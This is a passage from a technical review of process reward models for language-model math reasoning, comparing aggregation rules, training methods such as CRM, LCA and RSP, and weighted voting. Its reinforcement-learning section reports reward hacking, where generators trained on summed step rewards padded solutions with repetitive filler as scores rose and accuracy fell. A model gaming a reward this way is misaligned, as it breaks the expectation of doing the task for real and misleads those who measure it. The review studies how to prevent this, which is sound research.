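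CRM's lead was larger in beam search, which keeps extending the highest-scoring partial solutions. With 100 samples on the MATH problems, CRM reached 63.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, against 58.8% for the best baseline, and 64.1% against 61.1% with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. With the Llama scorer, CRM was slightly behind, 41.0% to 41.3%. Beam search compares unfinished solutions that may have taken different routes, and S(t) has the same meaning for all of them. PQM's ranking loss doesn't fix the level of its scores, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things in two solutions.

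### Training through a soft maximum

CRM requires knowing where a solution went wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tries to learn this from final answers alone, using learnable credit assignment (LCA). LCA borrows from multiple-instance learning, where a label applies to a whole set and the set is positive if at least one member is. In LCA, each solution is a set of prefixes, one ending at each step, and a prefix is positive if it contains an error.

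The scorer gives each prefix an error probability p_t. If a single erroneous prefix makes the solution wrong, the natural solution score is the maximum of these probabilities, or the minimum when scores measure correctness. But when trained through the maximum, the scorer soon gave near-zero error probabilities to every prefix except the last, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the answer. The scorer had become an ORM, and its ability to locate errors collapsed.

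LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favors high error probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / (exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)).

The temperature α sets how strongly P favors the higher error probabilities. As α approaches 0, P approaches the maximum, and for very large α it approaches the mean. With error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, P is 0.92 at α = 0.2 and 0.67 at α = 1, while the maximum is 0.95 and the mean 0.50. The loss is −log P for a wrong answer and −log(1 − P) for a right one. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the loss depends on the scorer's output for all of them, not just the last.

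During training, LCA treats the weights as constants when it adjusts the step scores. Otherwise, training on a wrong solution would give an extra upward push to the prefixes with the highest error probabilities and could push down those with low ones. An early wrong guess about where the error is would then reinforce itself. In a controlled test, holding the weights constant raised the average F1 score on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3.

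The paper proves that, under a mild assumption about the data, the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss if α is small enough. Its main experiments use α = 1, which is not small for scores between 0 and 1, because the largest weight is then at most about 2.7 times the smallest. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at the last step and the scorer gives the ideal error probabilities, 0 for the first nine steps and 1 for the last. Then P is only 0.23, although the solution is certainly wrong. The scorer can reduce this loss by raising the error probabilities of sound early steps, and only the resulting increase in loss on correct solutions discourages this. At α = 0.2, P would be 0.94. The paper acknowledges a trade-off, since a very small α leaves most erroneous prefixes with almost no training signal.

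With final answers from Math-Shepherd as labels and a 7-billion-parameter model, LCA averaged an F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench. PQM averaged 38.1, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels averaged 27.8. PQM scored higher than LCA on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. In best-of-N on MATH problems, LCA averaged 55.2% over three generators and three values of N, compared with 54.2% and 53.8% for the two baselines that also used the product.

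The product is an odd choice of rule for LCA, because each LCA score refers to a whole prefix, and such scores suit the minimum better. The experiments train the scorer through one rule and select solutions with another.

LCA's best results came from cleaner labels. On 30,000 PRM800K solutions, the researchers labelled a solution as wrong if annotators had found any error in it, then discarded the error locations. On solutions in 14 subjects, the resulting scorer reached an F1 score of 46.0, close to the 49.5 of a PRM trained on the same annotators' step labels. These experiments show that LCA can recover much of the information about where errors are, but the solution labels came from judgments about steps, which took more work than checking final answers.

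### Allowing for repairs

CRM and LCA both assume that a solution never recovers from an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* drops this assumption. Its method, reasoning state propagation (RSP), estimates two probabilities for each step: a break probability a_t, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability b_t, that it resolves an existing error. If g_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

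g_t = g_{t−1}(1 − a_t) + (1 − g_{t−1})b_t, with g₀ = 1.

If every b_t is zero, g_T is the product of the terms 1 − a_t, as in CRM. Suppose a solution has four steps with break probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the repair probability is 0.80 at the third step and 0.05 at the others. The values of g after each step are then 0.95, 0.10, 0.81 and 0.78. Without repairs, the final value would be 0.09. RSP uses the final value as the solution score, so an error that is likely to have been repaired lowers the score only slightly.

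The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log g_t when the reasoning is valid and −log(1 − g_t) otherwise. RSP applies it at every step that has a human label, and at the last step of solutions that have only an outcome label. Since g_T depends on all the earlier break and repair probabilities, an outcome label also trains those.

Under this formula, changing g_t by a small amount changes g_T by that amount times the product of 1 − a_j − b_j over the later steps. If breaks and repairs each have a probability of 0.05, the factor is 0.9 per step, and after 20 steps only 12% of the effect remains. This is reasonable, because an early mistake has little effect on the outcome of a solution that often breaks and recovers. But it also means the scorer learns less from outcome labels about early steps in long solutions.

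The researchers trained RSP on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions with outcome labels, which a language model had filtered. They then selected among 8 to 128 solutions per MATH problem from six generators. The last column is for a generator from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which reasons at length and can revise its own steps.

| Scorer | Labels | Average accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 generator |
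|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (one sample) | none | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Ordinary PRM | steps | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| CRM | steps | 72.1% | 52.1% |
| CRM with an added outcome loss | both | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Outcome label as the target for every step | outcomes | 73.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | steps, a much larger set | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| RSP | both | **74.4%** | **63.3%** |

The last column is consistent with the idea that scorers without a repair probability mishandle solutions that correct themselves. The ordinary PRM did worse than taking one sample, and CRM barely did better. But outcome labels closed most of the gap without any repair probability, and fixing b_t at zero in RSP lowered the average over the six generators by only 0.8 points.

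The comparison also favors RSP because it used the final step's score for every PRM, which suits RSP but not PRMs trained on correctness labels that stop at the first error. A better rule for the Qwen PRM could easily erase RSP's 0.3-point lead over it.

### When a learned rule only rebuilds an ORM

Outcome labels set the target for the solution score, but many sets of step scores give the same solution score. If step scores are multiplied, a wrong four-step solution with a target of 0.1 could have one step at 0.1 and three at 1, in any order, or all four at about 0.56, with the same training loss. What the scorer learns about individual steps therefore depends on comparisons between solutions and on how training divides the error among the steps.

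In CRM, the loss −log(1 − S(T)) raises the log-odds of each step's hazard in proportion to the hazard's current value, so the steps with the highest hazards get the largest increases, whether or not those steps are wrong. This may help explain what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed the loss that uses the location of the first error.

| Solutions with a known error location | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
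|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| ORM, for comparison | 51.6% | 51.8% | 49.2% |

Without any locations, CRM did worse than the ORM. Its accuracy also fell as the number of candidates rose, which means some wrong solutions received very high scores. Training through the product did not remove the need for step labels, but labeling half of the solutions worked about as well as labeling all of them.

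RSP shows a milder version of the same pattern. Training it on outcomes alone lowered its best-of-N score by only 0.2 points but its F1 on ProcessBench by 9.6 points. The outcome-only version was practically a good ORM for choosing between finished solutions. Step labels helped in locating errors and in beam search, where the full method beat the outcome-only version by 2.7 points.

So training through the rule is worthwhile when at least some solutions have step labels and the scores are useful before the solution is finished. If the only labels are final answers and the only task is best-of-N, an ORM is simpler, and these experiments give little reason to expect a more elaborate structure to do better.

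Fitting a small rule to a PRM's scores is useful when a researcher has a modest number of checked solutions and it is unclear what the scores mean. The fitted rule can show whether the lowest score or the last one predicts success, but it can't recover information that the scores lack. Giving the rule the hidden states or the text removes this limit but makes it an ORM, so it needs as much data as any other ORM.

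### The return as an aggregation rule

Reinforcement learning with a PRM reward r_t for each step also needs a return, which combines the rewards from a given step onwards. The standard return is the discounted sum r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where γ is at most 1. This sum is an aggregation rule, and training will exploit its weaknesses much more thoroughly than best-of-N does, because the generator learns to write whatever scores well.

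When rewards lie between 0 and 1, summing them favors longer solutions. If γ is 1, ten steps with rewards of 0.9 total 9 and thirty total 27, even if twenty of the thirty are filler. PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum with the minimum of the future rewards. If four steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 2.8 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding a step at 0.9 raises the sum to 3.7 but leaves the minimum unchanged, so the generator can increase its return only by improving its weakest step.

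A soft minimum turns this return into rewards for individual steps. It multiplies each r_t by a weight proportional to exp(−r_t/τ), where τ is a small temperature and the weights sum to 1. At τ = 0.1, the four rewards become about 0.001, 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. Their sum is 0.203, close to the minimum, so the method works with software that sums rewards. The return is about 0.2 for every step up to and including the weakest one, and close to 0 after it.

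*The Weakest Link Tells It All* cites PURE as evidence that a minimum-form return substantially reduces reward hacking. But according to Zhang and colleagues, PURE's paper states that the method becomes prone to reward hacking without verifiable rewards, which come from checking the final answer against a known solution.

CRM also sums step rewards but defines them differently. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), the change in log S(t) caused by that step, so the rewards of a whole solution add up to log S(T). No reward is above zero, so filler can't raise the total. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with each kind of reward. The table averages their results on six mathematics benchmarks.

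| Source of step rewards | Without verifiable rewards | With verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not reported |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. This did not happen with CRM. CRM's lead over PURE is less certain, since nearly half of it comes from one 30-problem exam, on which CRM solved 13 problems and PURE solved 8.

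Two further runs test the effects of the scorer and the rule separately. Using 1 − h(t) as CRM's reward, without the logarithm, lowered the average to 36.8%. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores gave 35.3%, no better than before. This suggests that the scorer and the return have to fit each other. However, the two runs have identical figures on four of the six benchmarks, which may be a copying error. Separately trained generators are unlikely to match this closely unless both barely changed in training.

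CRM did less well in the RSP experiments, which used a version with an added outcome loss. Generators trained with CRM's rewards averaged 61.1%, compared with 63.0% for those trained on final answers alone and 65.4% for those trained with RSP's rewards. The RSP experiments applied step rewards only to problems on which every sampled solution had failed, so this result doesn't directly contradict CRM's better one.

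*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) is the source of the restriction to failed problems. It starts from GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of solutions for each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group average. If all the solutions fail, their rewards don't differ, so the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. With eight samples and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens 66% of the time. In the study, all of the 7-billion-parameter generator's solutions failed on 41.7% of MATH problems before training and on 79.2% of a harder set.

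One remedy is to reward each solution with the minimum or product of its step scores. Agrawal and colleagues object that a single biased step score can then distort the reward for the whole solution, and that the generator no longer learns which steps were good. They also found that the product of a strong PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions scored low. If every solution in the group is wrong, a perfect PRM's scores would give each one a reward of 0 under either rule, so the generator would again have nothing to learn from.

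VeriGate uses the verifiable reward when some solutions succeed and others fail, and uses the PRM only when all fail. It then gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The paper reports gains in average accuracy of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less reward hacking.

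Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all these sums, or multiplying them by a positive one, doesn't affect training. The proof doesn't cover a PRM that scores every step too high. If each step score is 0.1 too high, the sum rises by 0.4 for a step with 4 steps left, counting itself, and by 1.4 for a step with 14 left. Subtracting the average doesn't remove this difference, so VeriGate's return can still favor longer solutions, as the ordinary sum does. VeriGate uses the PRM only when every solution has failed, so the bias affects fewer updates, but those updates are on the hardest problems.

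## Weighted votes across candidates

Best-of-N uses only the top candidate's answer, while a weighted vote returns the answer with the largest total weight:

chosen answer = the answer a for which Σ w_i is largest, summing over the candidates i that reach a.

The weight w_i is usually the solution score R(S_i). If every weight is 1, the sum counts candidates, so equal weights give a majority vote. If the weight is instead the score raised to a power β, then β = 0 gives majority vote and β = 1 adds up the scores themselves. At a large enough β, the top candidate outweighs all the others together, so the vote picks the same answer as best-of-N.

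In the table of four candidates, A reaches the answer 12, B and D reach 15, and C reaches 18. Adding up their solution scores gives these totals:

| Rule | Total for 12 | Total for 15 | Total for 18 | Answer under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.69 | **1.18** | 0.60 | 12 |
| Minimum | 0.88 | **1.30** | 0.95 | 18 |
| Final step | 0.88 | **1.94** | 0.95 | 15 |
| Mean | 0.91 | **1.84** | 0.95 | 15 |

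The weighted vote returns 15 under all four rules, while best-of-4 returns three different answers across them. Every solution score in the example lies between 0.5 and 1, so two candidates that agree always have a higher combined score than a single one. The scores therefore don't affect the result, which is the same as a majority vote's and doesn't show which rule is right.

The scoring rules again give different results if the user wants a solution as well as an answer. Uesato and colleagues pick the winning answer by vote and then return the highest-scoring candidate that reaches it. In the example, that candidate is D under the product, the minimum and the mean, but B under the final-step rule.

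The choice of scoring rule can also change the result of a weighted vote without changing which solution best-of-N picks. The product and the geometric mean rank solutions of equal length identically. Suppose one 30-step solution scores 0.97 on every step, and several other 30-step solutions, which share a different answer, score 0.90 on every step. The products are 0.401 and 0.042, so the first solution outweighs nine of the others. The geometric means are 0.97 and 0.90, so two of the others outweigh the first. With long solutions, the product brings a weighted vote close to best-of-N, while an average brings it close to majority vote.

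### From verifiers to PRMs

The method is slightly older than the best-known PRMs. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to estimate the probability that a solution reaches the right answer, and weighted each solution's vote by this probability. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, 20 from each of five prompts. On GSM8K, the three ways of choosing an answer compared as follows:

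| Generator | Majority vote | Best-of-100 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | **30.6%** |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | **68.9%** |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | **82.3%** |

These OpenAI models are long obsolete, but the last row still shows that the same verifier scores can lose to majority vote by 14 points when used to pick a single winner, yet improve on it when used as weights. Best-of-N fails whenever a wrong solution gets the top score. If each of 50 wrong solutions has a 1% chance of a falsely high score, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets such a score. In a weighted vote, one such score adds at most 1 to a wrong answer's total.

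Adding voting to the verifier did not improve results on CLUTRR, a test of working out family relationships from short stories. Majority vote reached at most 45.9%, while the verifier alone reached at least 93.2%. Combining them lowered the verifier's result by 0.7 points for one generator and did not change it for the other two.

The "step-aware" part affects only training. Li and colleagues added a loss at the end of each step. In a wrong solution, they labelled a step as bad if no right solution contained an equivalent step, and they labelled every later step as bad too. The weight was still the verifier's probability for the whole solution, so they needed no rule for combining step scores. Across six comparisons, the step labels changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, much less than the choice between best-of-N and a vote did.

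Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues used the same formula with 96 samples and both kinds of reward model. This lowered the final-answer error rate by about one percentage point compared with best-of-96, and by slightly more for generators trained with reinforcement learning.

Lightman and colleagues also tried weighted voting and reported, without figures, that it "did not noticeably improve performance". Their main test had 500 problems, so a one-point gain like that of Uesato and colleagues would have been five problems and easy to overlook. There was also less to gain. Adding up scores moves the choice towards the majority's answer, which helps only where the majority is right and the PRM is wrong, and their PRM was far more accurate than majority vote. On 84 problems from the AMC high-school competitions, for example, best-of-100 with the PRM solved 53.2% and majority vote 32.8%.

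The 2023 Math-Shepherd results fit this explanation. For one generator, voting with the PRM's scores lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 87.1% to 86.3% but raised it on the harder MATH problems from 37.3% to 38.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that voting may lower accuracy when the reward model is strong enough for the task. After reinforcement learning had improved the generator, the PRM was weaker relative to the solutions it had to judge, and voting raised accuracy on both datasets, from 88.4% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 41.1% to 43.5% on MATH.

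### The best weights for two possible answers

None of these papers shows that the score itself is the right weight. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, X and Y, equally plausible in advance. Each candidate i is right with a known probability p_i, independently of the others. If X is correct, every candidate for X is right and every candidate for Y is wrong, so the probability of the observed votes is the product of p_i over the candidates for X times the product of 1 − p_i over those for Y. If Y is correct, the roles swap. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

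Σ log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) over candidates for X − Σ log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) over candidates for Y.

X is more likely than Y when this difference is positive. The best weight is therefore the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose one candidate with p = 0.9 supports X and two with p = 0.6 support Y. Adding the scores favors Y, by 1.2 to 0.9. Adding the log-odds instead gives 2.20 for X and 2 × 0.405 = 0.81 for Y, so X should win. Direct calculation confirms this, since the votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if X is right and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if Y is, which makes X four times as likely. It would take six candidates at 0.6 to outweigh the one at 0.9.

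Log-odds weights and summed scores also differ for poor solutions. A candidate with p = 0.5 has a log-odds weight of 0, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, so it counts against its own answer. With summed scores, even the worst solution adds a little to its answer's total. Three candidates at 0.2 with the same answer therefore beat one at 0.55, by 0.60 to 0.55, although each of the three is probably wrong.

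### Many possible answers

Most mathematics problems have far more than two possible answers. Two solvers who both make a mistake will then usually reach different wrong answers, so agreement is stronger evidence. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, a paper at the ICLR conference, derive the weight for m possible answers. They assume that a wrong solution is equally likely to reach any of the m − 1 wrong answers. If q is the generator's chance of solving the problem and s is the candidate's solution score, then

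w = log[P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term measures how much more often right solutions get the score s than wrong ones do. The second depends only on the generator and the problem. By Bayes' theorem, the first term and q together give the log-odds that the candidate is right, so the formula simplifies to log(p/(1 − p)) + log(m − 1). With two answers, log(m − 1) is zero.

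The extra term is the same for every candidate, but an answer's total includes it once for each candidate that supports the answer. With eleven possible answers, the term is log 10, or 2.30. The candidate at 0.9 then has a weight of 4.50 and the two at 0.6 have a combined weight of 5.42, so the pair wins. With five possible answers, the two sides tie. In this example, adding up raw scores picks the wrong answer when there are two to four possible answers and the right one when there are six or more.

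In the four-candidate example, the rules disagree again when the votes use log-odds weights without the extra term. The product returns 12, the minimum returns 18, and the final-step rule and the mean return 15, the same answers they give in best-of-4. Adding the extra term switches the product to 15 if there are three possible answers, but the minimum switches only if there are at least seven. The result therefore depends on both the rule and how widely wrong answers scatter.

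Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. If half of the mistaken solutions to a geometry problem fail to halve the base, the answer they share will get many votes. Each vote for an answer that half of all mistaken solutions would reach should get an extra term of only about log 2, or 0.69, even if a hundred other wrong answers are possible.

### Shared errors and miscalibrated scores

The derivation assumes that candidates err independently once the right answer is fixed, but candidates from one generator often make the same errors. Suppose ten of them rely on the same doubtful reading of the question and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. Adding their log-odds gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But if they are all right when that reading is right and all wrong when it is wrong, their answer still has only a 60% chance of being right. A PRM may also give ten similar solutions the same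 undeserved high score, which inflates the total further.

Kuang and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation of their method. Varying the prompts may reduce the problem. With code-davinci-002 and 100 samples per problem, Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of majority vote on GSM8K from 76.7% to 80.0% by using five prompts instead of one. But more variety isn't always better, since using 100 prompts with one sample each lowered accuracy to 73.0%.

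Miscalibrated scores matter more in a vote than in best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one candidate is right with probability 0.81, and two others that share an answer are each right with probability 0.36. If the PRM outputs these probabilities, the single candidate wins the summed vote, 0.81 to 0.72. If it outputs their square roots, 0.9 and 0.6, the pair wins, 1.2 to 0.9. Best-of-N picks the single candidate in both cases.

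Log-odds weights are especially sensitive to errors in scores near 1. If a PRM reports 0.99 for solutions that are right 80% of the time, the summed weight is about a quarter too large, but the log-odds weight is more than three times what it should be (4.60 instead of 1.39). Scores should therefore be calibrated on checked solutions, or at least capped, before they are converted to log-odds weights.

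The solution score used in the formula must estimate the probability that the answer is right. The final step's score from a well-trained success PRM does this. A researcher who uses the minimum or mean of the step scores instead would usually have to convert it into such an estimate first, using checked solutions.

### Minimum and final-step scores in a vote

*SCAN*, which trains PRMs on partly denoised Monte Carlo labels, tested two aggregation rules under both best-of-8 and a summed vote. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the solutions. The two scorers, Base and Pro, differ in their training data. The table shows the average over four mathematics benchmarks and the result on OlympiadBench, the hardest of them.

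| Scorer and rule | Average, best-of-8 | Average, vote | OlympiadBench, best-of-8 | OlympiadBench, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, minimum | 69.1% | 69.3% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| Base, final step | 69.3% | 69.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Pro, minimum | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% | 46.7% |
| Pro, final step | 68.9% | 69.3% | 44.2% | 45.5% |

Majority vote without scores averaged 68.7%, and pass@8 was 75.7%. The paper recommends voting with the minimum step score for a single accurate answer, but this beats best-of-8 with the minimum by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. Voting raised accuracy on the MATH problems by 0.5 to 0.9 points in all four rows.

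Voting's clearer effect is to narrow the gap between the rules. Across the two scorers and four benchmarks, the minimum and the final-step rule differed by an average of 0.84 points under best-of-8 and 0.39 points in a vote. The largest gap, on OlympiadBench with the Pro scorer, shrank from 3.5 points to 1.2, partly because voting lowered the better rule's accuracy by a full point. The majority answer was correct on only 43.0% of these problems, so agreement was a poor guide to correctness.

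### Separating score from frequency

A summed vote combines two quantities, because the total for an answer is the number of its supporters times their average score. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, propose two other ways to combine them, both using the minimum as the solution score:

- The hybrid majority reward vote returns the most common answer if at least half of the candidates reach it. Otherwise it falls back on best-of-N.
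- The weighted reward-frequency vote computes each answer's frequency and the mean score of its supporters. It rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the answers becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then takes a weighted average of the two. The experiments give both equal weight.

The rescaling discards the size of the differences. If the candidates reach only two answers, each rescaled quantity is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. So when the more frequent answer has the lower mean score, the two answers tie, whether the votes split 65 to 63 or 127 to 1. The four-candidate example, with three answers, also ends in a tie, because 15 is the most frequent answer but has the lowest mean score, while 18 has the highest mean score but comes from only one candidate.

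Han and colleagues tested both methods on 500 MATH problems and 400 from GSM-Plus, with up to 128 candidates per problem. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, both methods beat majority vote and best-of-N for each of three PRMs, and the weighted reward-frequency vote was usually more robust. They report these accuracies only in charts. They also leave out the ordinary summed vote, so it's unclear whether rescaling improves on adding up the scores.

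When GPT-4o generated the solutions, two of the three PRMs did much better than majority vote on GSM-Plus, and with those PRMs neither method improved on best-of-N. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining votes with PRM scores when majority vote does at least about as well as the PRM.

In their analysis of individual problems, all 128 solutions from the Qwen generator were right on more than half of the 500 MATH problems, and none was right on roughly 100. The choice of method can therefore affect only the remaining problems, fewer than 150. On these, majority vote was reliable when more than 60 of the 128 solutions were right and often failed when fewer than 20 were. Best-of-N recovered some of those rare right answers but also made mistakes on problems where the majority was correct. The weighted reward-frequency vote did better than the hybrid when between 20 and 40 solutions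 were right.

### Fitting the weights to the models

Kuang and colleagues set out to explain why best-of-N with a PRM sometimes loses to majority vote. They paired five generators with seven PRMs and compared plain summed scores with weights fitted to each pair. Their most successful version uses

w = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(b / (1 − b)),

where s is the solution score and b is a threshold. A candidate that scores below b counts against its answer. They chose b by accuracy on 1,000 problems with known answers, then tested on other MATH problems with 32 candidates each. The table gives averages over the five generators for the five PRMs that the paper reports in detail.

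| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Summed scores | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K 7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | **57.6%** |
| Qwen2.5-PRM 7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | **63.3%** |
| Llama3.1-PRM-Mistral 8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | **62.6%** |
| Llama3.1-PRM-DeepSeek 8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | **61.5%** |
| Skywork-PRM 1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | **65.9%** |

Majority vote doesn't use the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The 59.2% in the last row suggests that this PRM scored different candidates or problems. The figures in that row can be compared with each other but not with those in other rows.

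Best-of-32 lost to majority vote with one PRM and beat it with the other four. On 300 problems from a separate MATH test set, with 112 candidates each, best-of-N lost to majority vote with three of the five PRMs. A plain summed vote beat majority vote in all ten of these averages. It also beat best-of-N whenever best-of-N trailed majority vote or led it by less than two points, but lost to best-of-N in the three cases where that lead was more than 4.5 points.

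The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In Li and colleagues' davinci results, the verifier beat majority vote by 5.7 points, and a weighted vote still added 3.6. But the pattern agrees with the Math-Shepherd results, and a researcher can use it to choose a method after comparing majority vote and best-of-N on only a few hundred checked problems.

The fitted log-odds vote beat best-of-N in all ten averages and beat summed scores in nine. The paper emphasizes the savings in computation and reports that the fitted vote matched the accuracy of summed scores with 37.1% of the samples on the larger problem set and 21.3% on the smaller one. The gains in accuracy are smaller, about 2.0 and 0.8 points across the five PRMs in the tables. Accuracy rises slowly with the number of samples, so a small gain is equivalent to many more samples.

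Kuang and colleagues also take the fact that all the fitted thresholds were above zero as proof that low scores need negative weights. The log-odds formula almost guaranteed this result, because they searched only for values of b between 0 and 1, and any b inside that range makes some weights negative. A linear version, w = s − b, gives better evidence because b could range from −1 to 1, with b = 0 giving the plain summed vote. Its best thresholds were still above zero for all five generators. Under this linear formula, in the earlier case of one candidate at 0.9 and two at 0.6, the single candidate wins if b is above 0.3.

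Estimating every term of the theoretical formula worked less well than this one-parameter shortcut. The estimates of q, the generator's chance of solving the problem, were off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs, and the meaning of a given score varied widely between problems. A simulation removed this variation by drawing all scores for right solutions from one distribution and all scores for wrong ones from another. There the full formula did best, with 57.1% against 55.8% for the fitted log-odds vote, which suggests that the theory is sound but hard to apply. The paper doesn't say which aggregation rule produced each solution's score, so its fitted thresholds may not carry over to a PRM used with another rule.

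The fitted weights did transfer between subjects. The test used VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues' multi-subject PRM, with 16 candidates per question. Weights fitted on one of 11 subjects averaged 58.2% accuracy on the others, compared with 57.6% for summed scores, 57.0% for best-of-16 and 54.4% for majority vote.

### When best-of-N is the better choice

A right answer that the generator rarely finds can win a summed vote only if its score is much higher than its rivals' scores. As N grows, the total for each answer becomes proportional to the answer's frequency times its mean score. Suppose 5% of solutions reach the right answer and score 0.9, while 40% share a wrong answer and score 0.3. The products are 0.045 and 0.12, so the wrong answer wins, and more samples make this more certain. Best-of-N returns the right answer as long as no wrong solution scores above 0.9. Log-odds weights also work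 here, because a score of 0.3 gives the common answer a negative weight.

The law questions in the experiment with VersaPRM look like such a case. Majority vote reached 35.8%, the summed vote reached 43.2%, and best-of-16 reached 45.3%. The fitted log-odds vote matched best-of-16. With about 100 test questions, the summed vote and best-of-16 differ by only two questions.

Unlike best-of-N, voting also requires a program to recognize when two answers are the same. Uesato and colleagues point out that their method relies on exact matches, which suits GSM8K because all its answers are whole numbers. On other datasets, "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" would split the vote for one answer unless a program first converted them to a common form.

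Proofs, essays and plans usually have no short answer to compare. Two correct proofs may share hardly a line, and grouping them by the theorem they prove puts every candidate in the same group. Programs are an intermediate case, since two programs can count as agreeing if they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Where no such comparison exists, each candidate forms its own group, so a weighted vote reduces to best-of-N and the choice of aggregation rule has its full effect.

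## How far reported gains depend on the rule

Most papers that introduce a PRM report its best-of-N accuracy under one aggregation rule, so readers can't tell whether another rule would have changed the result. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues at Qwen gives the accuracy of eleven PRMs under the final-step rule, the product and the minimum. Changing the rule often changes accuracy as much as changing the PRM does.

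### Eleven PRMs under three rules

The appendix extends the team's best-of-8 test with a 7-billion-parameter generator. Six of the seven benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and the seventh, MMLU STEM, contains multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and technology. All the PRMs scored the same solutions, and all three rules used the same step scores, so for any one PRM, only the rule can cause a difference in results. The team repeated the test with a 72-billion-parameter generator, then ran both generators on Chinese benchmarks.

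The table shows eight of the eleven PRMs with the smaller generator. The first is the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released. The team trained Qwen-PRM800K and Qwen-Math-Shepherd (names shortened here) on public data for comparison. Each figure is an unweighted average over the seven benchmarks.

| PRM | Source of step labels | Final step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, kept where a model judge agreed | 66.1% | **67.6%** | 67.1% |
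| Qwen-PRM800K | people | 64.7% | 64.9% | **65.6%** |
| Qwen-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4%** | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1% | 64.2% | **64.5%** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9% | **64.2%** | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1% | **64.9%** | 63.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | not described | **65.6%** | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | final answers only | 58.9% | 62.0% | **63.0%** |

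Majority vote averaged 66.2% on these solutions. The released PRM averaged 1.4 points higher with the product of the step scores and 0.9 higher with the minimum, but 0.1 lower with the final step's score. The team used the product for its main results and reported that the PRM beat majority vote on all seven benchmarks, which was also true with the minimum. With the final step's score, the PRM won on five benchmarks but lost on MMLU STEM and on Minerva Math, a set of science problems that require calculation.

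A user can lose this gain by leaving a software default unchanged. Scorio, a package for selecting among sampled solutions, can score a solution by its final step or by the minimum, mean, product or maximum of its step scores, and it uses the final step by default.

In the Qwen test, the median gap between a PRM's best and worst rules is 1.0 points with the smaller generator and 1.1 with the larger. Differences between PRMs are often smaller than this. With the product rule, seven of the eleven PRMs average between 64.2% and 64.9%.

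Among the ten PRMs with at most 8 billion parameters, rankings depend heavily on the rule. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B is practically tied for second place under the product but comes eighth under the final-step rule. It is 0.1 points ahead of Skywork-PRM-7B under the product and 2.5 points behind it under the final-step rule.

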